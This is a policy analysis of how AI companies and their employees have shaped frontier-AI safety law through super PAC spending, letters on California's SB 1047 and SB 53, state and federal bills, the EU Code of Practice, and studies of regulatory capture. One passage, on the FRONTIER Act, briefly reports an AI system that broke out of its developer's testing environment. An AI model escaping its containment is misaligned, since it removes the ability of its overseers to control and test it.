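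Dream NYC is the best evidence that belief influences campaign spending. Brockman and the employee who funded Dream NYC both worked for OpenAI but funded opposite sides. The comparison is imperfect because it involves only two people, and their wealth and jobs differ greatly.

Voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either of the two leading candidates, so Bores's defeat was not a rejection of regulation. Many voters probably had other priorities. Fortune (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen faster than that of any other issue.

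### The retreat before November

After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future. He had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but backed out. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites the New York Times as dating his withdrawal to September. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

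OpenAI still had a commercial stake in light regulation at the end of those three months, so an explanation based only on that stake would not have predicted Brockman's withdrawal. A broader explanation that included the risk of angering researchers and losing them to a rival could have.

Both networks also mostly stayed out of contested general-election races, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October, by Sledge's count. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports another reason from Leading the Future, that primary money does more to make a candidate known and to shape the candidate's approach to AI. Both reasons could be true, but Leading the Future was not short of money, since it still had $34 million in October.

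The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million) on the Republican Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Two other Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, each lost after Leading the Future had spent more than $500,000 on them. Public First also supported several Republicans who lost.

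These defeats are weak evidence of a revolt against AI money in particular. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. But the president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five biggest races. Local votes on data centers are better evidence of a backlash because people were voting directly on the issue. They voted against the data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, although these measures were not about frontier safety.

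### An industry on both sides

Public First, with Anthropic as the largest known donor to its nonprofit, says it spent more on elections than Leading the Future did. That contradicts the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Claims that "industry" opposes safety rules therefore need to specify which part of the industry.

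The two sides don't correspond neatly to companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the super PACs, and OpenAI employees gave money to both sides. Investors with shares in many AI companies may also want different rules from a developer that already pays for extensive safety testing. As we would expect from Olson's theory, these groups can still cooperate on other matters. Both networks promote AI, and neither campaigns to stop its development.

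Anthropic's gifts do not show its motive. It would have to obey the state laws that Public First defends, but it could support them because it fears accidents, wants to raise its rivals' costs, or thinks customers may trust a company known for caution.

Spending records also can't show whether the money changed a law. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and spending by opponents of regulation may have helped prevent one, since blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, but bills often fail without anyone paying to stop them. Leading the Future also needs Congress to act, because the state laws it wants to override stay in force until then. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A law that overrides the states would also need 60, and Democrats will have 56 seats, so neither network can get the federal law it wants without votes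 from both parties.

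## Why developers fought some bills and accepted others

Companies' letters to legislators contain details that their lobbying reports leave out, such as which clauses of a bill they dislike. The letters about California's SB 1047 are especially useful because most of the clauses that companies criticised are missing from SB 53, a narrower bill that the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote a year later. Some of the companies that objected to SB 1047 in 2024 accepted SB 53 in 2025.

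### What California dropped

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version would have required developers to set up safety practices before training a model and to assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state division would have overseen these requirements.

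The table compares SB 1047 after its last amendments with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer publishes a plan and must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Developer publishes a plan, chooses most of its contents and must follow it |
| Release | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No restriction |
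| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | Quality of the safety plan helps decide liability | No new liability |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check who buys large amounts of computing power | No requirement |
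| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

A first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer $10 million for even the cheapest model the bill covered, ten times the maximum penalty under SB 53. The gap would have grown with the cost of training.

### What the companies wrote in 2024

Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators changed it. It wanted each company to decide what went into its own safety plan. Under its proposal, the state would step in before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the new state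 division and the checks on cloud customers, and to allow 15 days for incident reports.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August and rejected almost everything in the bill. It objected to the audits, the penalties, the shutdown requirement and the need to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. It also argued that the bill favoured closed models over open ones and violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate trade.

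Some of the firm's evidence was weak. To show that the bill would soon reach start-ups, it counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model it already covered, and the threshold for training a model from scratch was more than three times as high.

In mid-August, legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. They dropped the proposed division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day that it opposed the bill.

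OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise. He also warned of a "patchwork of state laws", engineers leaving California, and losing ground to China. He didn't propose changing any clause. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

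These two letters come close to a controlled comparison. Both companies were based in San Francisco, sold similar products, and already had voluntary safety frameworks like the plan the bill required. Different beliefs about the risk therefore explain their disagreement much better than the cost of compliance does. The letters can't rule out that Anthropic also had more to gain commercially from a reputation for caution.

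Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, ThePrint reported, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable for AI development. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, publicly supported the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) opposed it, thanking legislators for the amendments but still seeing "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers.

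### How SB 53 won acceptance

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), but that early version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety frameworks in July 2025, after the academics' report, and legislators removed an audit requirement before the final vote.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. OpenAI did not endorse it, but its objections had narrowed. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a limited version of this idea, letting a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

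SB 53 closely resembles the bill that Anthropic had proposed 14 months earlier. It lets companies decide most of what their plans contain, gives them 15 days to report most incidents, and creates no new regulator. The main difference is that SB 53 leaves out liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". Anthropic accepted this weaker law even though it had warned in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval.

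This does not fit well with a simple interest-based explanation, in which developers ask for as little regulation as possible. It is easier to explain if Anthropic wanted its rivals to adopt the practices it already followed. In its August letter, Anthropic complained that some companies had no safety plan and that others had been vague about theirs. It may have complained because it wanted to burden those rivals or because it feared they would cause accidents.

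### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required safety plans and incident reports, and would also have prohibited the release of "high-risk models", according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). While the bill awaited Governor Hochul's signature, Leading the Future attacked it as one of the state laws that would "open the door for China to win".

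The amendments that Hochul demanded in December removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law is still stricter than California's on reporting deadlines and state oversight. Rebecca Kern, a reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the legislation.

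Both companies also took part in negotiations over Illinois SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026. Its annual audit is the clearest case of large developers accepting a duty that California had dropped. But the Illinois audit is narrower than the one SB 1047 would have required, which covered compliance with the whole bill, including its duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic had worried that this language was too ambiguous.

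A bill can fail even if developers support it or it resembles laws they have accepted. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill shared SB 53's computing threshold, its $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties and its 15-day deadline, though it also had child-safety rules for chatbots. Broadband Breakfast reported that a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. The White House had less influence over New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, than over Utah's Republican legislators. She signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued his order against state AI laws.

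### Testing the stated objections

The objection about cost mainly concerned start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle certifications, while small ones would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The later state laws largely address this by reserving the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the firm still funded Leading the Future's campaign against those laws. It may expect legislators to lower the thresholds, or some of its start-ups to grow past them. It also has a stake in OpenAI, whose revenue is already well above them.

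The cost of compliance was never a convincing objection from the largest developers. Anthropic told Newsom that even SB 1047 "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", and Anthropic and OpenAI both later negotiated over a law with compulsory audits.

Developers have given way on reporting deadlines. In July 2024 Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract staff dealing with an incident, but it then helped shape a New York law with the same deadline. Either the objection was less important than it had seemed or Anthropic thought the rest of the law justified accepting the deadline. No American state has yet made developers accept a ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom vetoed one proposed ban, and New York's legislators removed the other.

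Protecting trade secrets was a practical problem that legislators could fix. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that competitors might obtain a developer's confidential safety reports through a public-records request. SB 53 exempts incident reports from such requests and lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish.

Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 1047 would create new liability, and the state laws that followed avoided doing so. Developers' acceptance of those laws is therefore not evidence that they would accept a law that made it easier for victims to sue. There is such evidence for Anthropic, which asked in its 2024 letters for liability in return for less supervision beforehand.

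OpenAI's objection to state laws changed most. In 2024 it wrote that regulation of frontier models must come from the federal government. By July 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was promoting "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws to create a national standard before Congress acts. Similar laws would address the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but by promoting them OpenAI abandons its claim that states lack the expertise to deal with weapons risks, which the New York and California laws also cover.

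The patchwork of state laws is also less of a burden on frontier developers than the term implies. Apart from emergencies, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's deadline and California's. An Illinois audit can examine the framework that California already requires. Compliance would be much harder if the laws contradicted each other. Matt Schruers of CCIA gave an example from online safety at a December debate that Keith covered, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

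Competition with China is the hardest objection to test, because it applies to any rule that burdens an American company. Andreessen Horowitz used it against SB 1047, and Leading the Future used it against the RAISE Act. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin used it to support the June 2026 draft of federal rules, arguing that fifty different state laws would cause the United States to fall behind. Because the argument can be used for or against a bill, it cannot explain why a developer fights one bill and accepts another. To explain that, people who make the argument would have to estimate how many months each bill would delay American developers, and none of the letters about SB 1047 does so.

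### Block, weaken, write, preempt

Companies that want to block a bill ask legislators to reject it or the governor to veto it. They give up little if this works, but have no say over the text if it fails. In Connecticut, for example, Governor Ned Lamont signed a bill that the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto, Broadband Breakfast reported.

A company trying to weaken a bill offers its support, or at least its silence, in return for amendments. Anthropic was unusually open about this in July 2024. It promised to support SB 1047 if legislators adopted all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they adopted only some. They adopted some, and Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill.

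Companies that write rules begin earlier and may add duties as well as remove them. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, includes outside evaluators and whistleblower protection. Writing the first version helps a company even if legislators later make it stricter, because they start from the company's definitions. Kern told Broadband Breakfast that federal legislation modelled on the New York and Illinois laws would face less industry resistance for this reason.

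Federal preemption removes state rules all at once, including those that companies failed to block, and companies can pursue it alongside any of the other strategies. Anthropic is the company most associated with support for state laws, but it also wants a national rule to replace part of them. Baker Botts explained that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

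### The rising price of preemption

Supporters of preemption first asked Congress to ban state AI rules and offered no federal safety rules in return. Each later attempt offered more, and the most recent proposal would barely restrict the states.

| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would owe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Power to regulate AI for 10 years | No new safety duties | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
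| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defense bill | Power to regulate AI | No agreed safety duties | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety plans and audits every six months | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties in three areas of catastrophic risk, with no time limit | Also independent verification and emergency orders | In committee |
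| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Also orders to correct inadequate safeguards | No bill text yet |

After Congress refused for the second time, Trump tried to act without it. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 created the Justice Department's task force and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Governors of both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states".

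Litigation may have worked in Colorado without a legal victory. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no authority to override state law.

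In making the case for a single rulebook, CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Of the 131 state AI laws he counted from 2025, only one, SB 53, was a frontier safety law. The estimate therefore concerns state AI regulation in general and provides little evidence that frontier safety laws are expensive.

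The June 2026 draft divided interest groups in a familiar way. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. Unions and consumer groups opposed it. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to get courts to strike down state laws.

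Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Hugging Face hack became public during that time. Houchin mentioned it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), describing an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. But the sponsors also needed to answer critics of the June draft.

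Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the new bill from nine organizations, none of which is a frontier developer. Two of the nine, Fathom and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, promote the kind of outside checks that the bill would require. The developers' absence is only weak evidence of reluctance, since Trahan's staff chose whom to quote. According to Saxena, Rep. Sam Liccardo said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. TechNet, which represents technology executives, responded to the bill by calling for a federal framework and praising the June draft as "a constructive starting point".

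Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections weakened his position, because Trahan could expect better terms in January. Politico reported that she might advance the bill without him, and that her version would add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau and colleagues note. Developers who had waited for preemption with fewer obligations now face more of them.

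Schruers said at the December debate that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". But he wants a single standard, which a federal floor would not provide if states kept adding stricter rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to go further. Companies could then have uniform rules, but at the highest standard. None of the three panelists confidently expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

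### Europe, where the developers are mostly foreign

The EU depends much less on frontier developers for jobs and investment than California does, although France has Mistral. If business power works as Lindblom described, European rules should therefore be stricter. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fit this prediction. By 2025 these duties were already law, so developers could no longer block them. Developers could still decide whether to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

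OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that European rules could slow AI development there. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

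Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the Act. It had to show compliance another way and could expect more questions from regulators. Signing was therefore attractive even to a company that disliked the law, so the signatures are poor evidence that the signers were enthusiastic about safety rules. Meta's stated reasons also don't show which of the three chapters mattered most to it.

xAI's partial signature is more informative because it separates safety from the other subjects. It also fits the company's behaviour in the United States, where Musk supported SB 1047 but xAI sued over Colorado's act, which was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. One company can consistently accept rules on catastrophic risk and fight other AI regulation. A study that counted its positions on "AI regulation" as a whole would miss this.

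In 2026 the EU adopted an omnibus law that postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. It moved the main group of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and it moved those for AI in regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the date when the Commission can start enforcing them.

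The high-risk duties fall on many European companies, dozens of which asked in 2025 for a two-year pause, while the general-purpose duties fall mostly on American developers. One would expect this if governments go easier on the companies they depend on. The official explanation, that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, was also true. The division between European and foreign companies is imperfect, since Mistral joined the call for a pause and signed the code within the same month.

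### Weaker bills, worse alternatives and changed minds

In California, the largest companies were less hostile to SB 53 than to SB 1047, largely because it was a weaker bill. Legislators had dropped the audits, the new liability and the restriction on release, so the companies' concern about those clauses was at least partly real. But weakness does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic later helped with stricter laws in New York and Illinois.

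Those companies may have feared worse laws. Congress had refused to preempt state laws in July and again in December 2025, so a developer that opposed every state bill could no longer count on federal preemption. Helping large states write similar laws would then be a sensible way to prevent less predictable ones. OpenAI's move from demanding federal rules to promoting "reverse federalism" fits this explanation well. One test of the explanation is whether developers become less helpful to states whenever preemption looks likely to pass.

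Anthropic's record gives some support to the belief-based explanation, because the company stated its expectations in advance. In August 2024 it told Newsom that AI could bring serious misuse within one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once developers knew more about what worked. It published its framework for federal regulation in June 2026, close to the start of that two-to-three-year window, and its draft bill followed. It also said in 2024 that it doubted Congress would act in time, so it accepted a state law on a subject it thought might belong to the federal government.

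But Anthropic's circumstances changed over the same two years. It grew much larger, so fixed compliance costs mattered less, and after the government halted its Fable model, it had a new reason to want a judge involved in such decisions. OpenAI's 2024 letter contains no comparable forecast, so its later support for mandatory rules could reflect a new view of the risk, a new political calculation or both.

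Developers' reactions to Trahan's floor would help distinguish these motives once she publishes the text. A developer that helped the states mainly to get one national rulebook should oppose a floor, even if the federal duties stay the same, because New York or Illinois could still go further. One that shares the states' view of the danger has less reason to object.

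## What interviews and document studies find about industry influence

California's legislators gave Anthropic much of what it asked for, but that does not prove the company captured the law. Its objections may have been sound, or legislators may have had other reasons to change the bill. Researchers have looked for broader evidence of industry influence in expert interviews, news articles and comments to federal agencies. They have learned a good deal about how companies try to influence AI policy, but much less about whether those attempts succeed.

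### What counts as capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that a rule can suit an industry without being a case of capture. Anyone who alleges capture must show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it, and that the industry's own actions caused the shift.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts its definition of regulatory capture partly from Carpenter's work. Under this definition, a company has not captured policy if it persuades legislators to improve a bill, or if it benefits from a bad rule that it did nothing to bring about. The definition covers rules that are too weak as well as the barriers to entry that Stigler stressed.

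The hardest part of showing capture is establishing what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes may think California moved away from the public interest when it dropped compulsory audits, while someone who also wants rapid innovation may think the same change improved the law. Unless the two agree on how to weigh those goals, evidence about lobbying will not settle whether the change was capture.

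### Seventeen interviews

Kevin Wei conducted the interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American civil society groups, and four with people at European ones. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

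| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies put their case directly to policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
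| Status | Policymakers defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give to campaigns or do favours for officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies deliberately slow down a regulator or standards body | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
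| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or other harm | 0 |

Each of the other five channels came up in three to six interviews. They include the "revolving door", through which staff move between government and industry, and influence over private auditors. One policy analyst pointed out that auditors attend the same events as the companies they assess. Influence over auditors matters more now that Illinois requires audits and Congress is considering licensed verifiers.

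Agenda-setting can influence policy without changing anyone's mind about a particular clause. Interviewees described companies that warned of an arms race with China or presented safety and innovation as opposites. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they have far more data than officials do. One think-tank executive worried that companies' published safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful, since self-regulation can be useful.

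Advocacy depends on access to officials, and industry has a lot of it. According to a count cited by one interviewee, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. But officials can meet a company often and still reject its requests.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most of those who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those experts were sceptical. One said developers weren't seeking protection from competition because their products weren't yet commercially successful. The other, an economist, said worrying about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Developers now have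 large revenues to protect, so the first reason is out of date. The economist's reason still holds for companies that train frontier models from scratch, but applies less to those that adapt existing ones.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it affected policy. Wei and colleagues tried to include people with different politics, but they found some interviewees through personal referrals, and their prepared list may have suggested answers. They interviewed no one from the developers, so the study cannot show how companies choose between channels. Some of the counts are also out of date. Interviewees named donations in only four interviews, but these took place before Leading the Future and Public First spent heavily on the midterms.

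### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in press reports. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then applied the list to two sets of articles.

The smaller set contained 25 articles, which they drew at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. For the larger set, they searched Google News for coverage around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only the Reuters articles because an earlier study had rated Reuters the most reliable source. They then narrowed these down by title and sampled 75.

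Two people labelled each article independently and then resolved their disagreements. They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. The two most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law. The annotators found a company disregarding existing law in 17% of all articles and misinterpreting it in 14%. The arguments they recorded most often as justification for such conduct were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is needless red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

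Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Many of their mechanisms would not meet Carpenter's standard even if every label were correct. For example, breaking a privacy law does not change it, and a company's public complaints about unfair rules may have no effect. The legal disputes in the articles were mostly about antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour, so they provide little evidence about frontier safety rules. The researchers nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. Their counts do not support that conclusion without other evidence about what the influence achieved.

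The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The difference probably reflects what people share on the forum and what Reuters covers. Lobbyists don't announce most of their meetings, so a count of news stories will miss much of what they do. It will also overrepresent public statements and court cases, which are easy to report.

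Labelling the articles required a lot of judgment. Before discussion, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some but not all of the same mechanisms for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. In one case, only one annotator labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. They dropped that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Discussion can correct mistakes like this, but the annotators initially disagreed so much that another team using the same list might produce quite different totals.

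Both studies describe companies' influence over academic research. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor the conference where their own paper appeared. Sponsorship evidently did not keep out a hostile paper, but it may still affect which subjects researchers choose and who can afford to study them.

### What companies put in writing

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Companies could exploit this process by submitting so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November manuscript by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), tested part of this idea by examining the evidence that different commenters cite.

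The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 agencies. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and files they could not read, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than other organizations did. For a comment of typical length, the statistical model predicts about four citations from a business, seven from a trade association, and nine or ten from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited much more law and government material than companies did, so companies may leave that work to their associations.

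More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations. In Tran and colleagues' figures, about 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the paper's discussion section, which says that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory.

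These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with references to research, but weaker evidence against information capture in general. Wagner was concerned about the volume of material, and longer comments contain many more citations, so comparing comments of equal length removes some of the effect she described. A developer's most valuable information may also be its own test results, which it can describe without citing anything.

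Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options open to policymakers. But a campaigner can cite research, law and government reports that all support the same conclusion. Tran and colleagues did not examine what the citations were for, so they cannot distinguish a balanced review from a well-documented argument for one side.

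Citations also cannot show whether agencies changed their rules in response to comments. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no corresponding change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. By contrast, research by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. Both findings could be true, since businesses could win a larger share of a small number of changes.

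### Safety rules as a shield, safety claims as a substitute

Critics of frontier safety policy have two nearly opposite worries about capture. Metcalf (2025) worries that safety rules will shield large developers from competition, while Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry that companies use claims about safety to avoid binding rules. In Tran and colleagues' summary of Yew and Judge's argument, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

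In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a broader version of the argument about shielding. He thinks laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench its largest companies, because those companies are well organized and regulators need their expertise. He would rely mostly on older, more general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud. He draws on history and economic theory, which give reasons to expect capture in AI but do not show that it has happened.

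If large developers use safety rules to shield themselves from competition, they should ask for expensive duties, oppose exemptions for smaller rivals, and gain market share once a law takes effect. The law would demand more of small companies than safety requires. If developers use safety claims as a substitute for rules, they should publish new commitments when legislators are close to acting, and then argue that these make legislation unnecessary. Legislation would then either fail or demand less of large companies than safety requires.

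The evidence so far fits the substitution argument somewhat better. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, and some described efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. One European expert gave another example of a weak rule, which would move duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. This arrangement backfired in the model by Laufer and colleagues. American state laws place the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the laws were meant to shield those developers from competition. But OpenAI and Anthropic also helped negotiate an Illinois law with compulsory audits, and a company that only wanted to avoid binding rules would have had little reason to do that.

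Both worries can be justified if they apply to different companies or different times. A developer might promote voluntary commitments as long as they prevent legislation, then try to shape the law once it seems inevitable. One former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

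A single rule can be too weak to make a leading developer safer and still put a smaller rival at a disadvantage. Suppose the leader already spends $100 million a year on safety tests and the rival spends $40 million. A law requiring the leader's tests would add nothing to the leader's costs and $60 million a year to the rival's. But the public would also benefit if the rival's models became safer. To call this capture, one would have to show that the public needed a different rule and that the leader's influence prevented it.

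The two arguments conflict in their extreme forms, because a law that costs companies nothing cannot keep competitors out. Combining them carelessly also makes them circular, because a company's support for a bill then counts as an attempt to keep competitors out, and its opposition counts as an attempt to avoid regulation. To prevent this, critics need to say in advance which companies they expect to support which duties.

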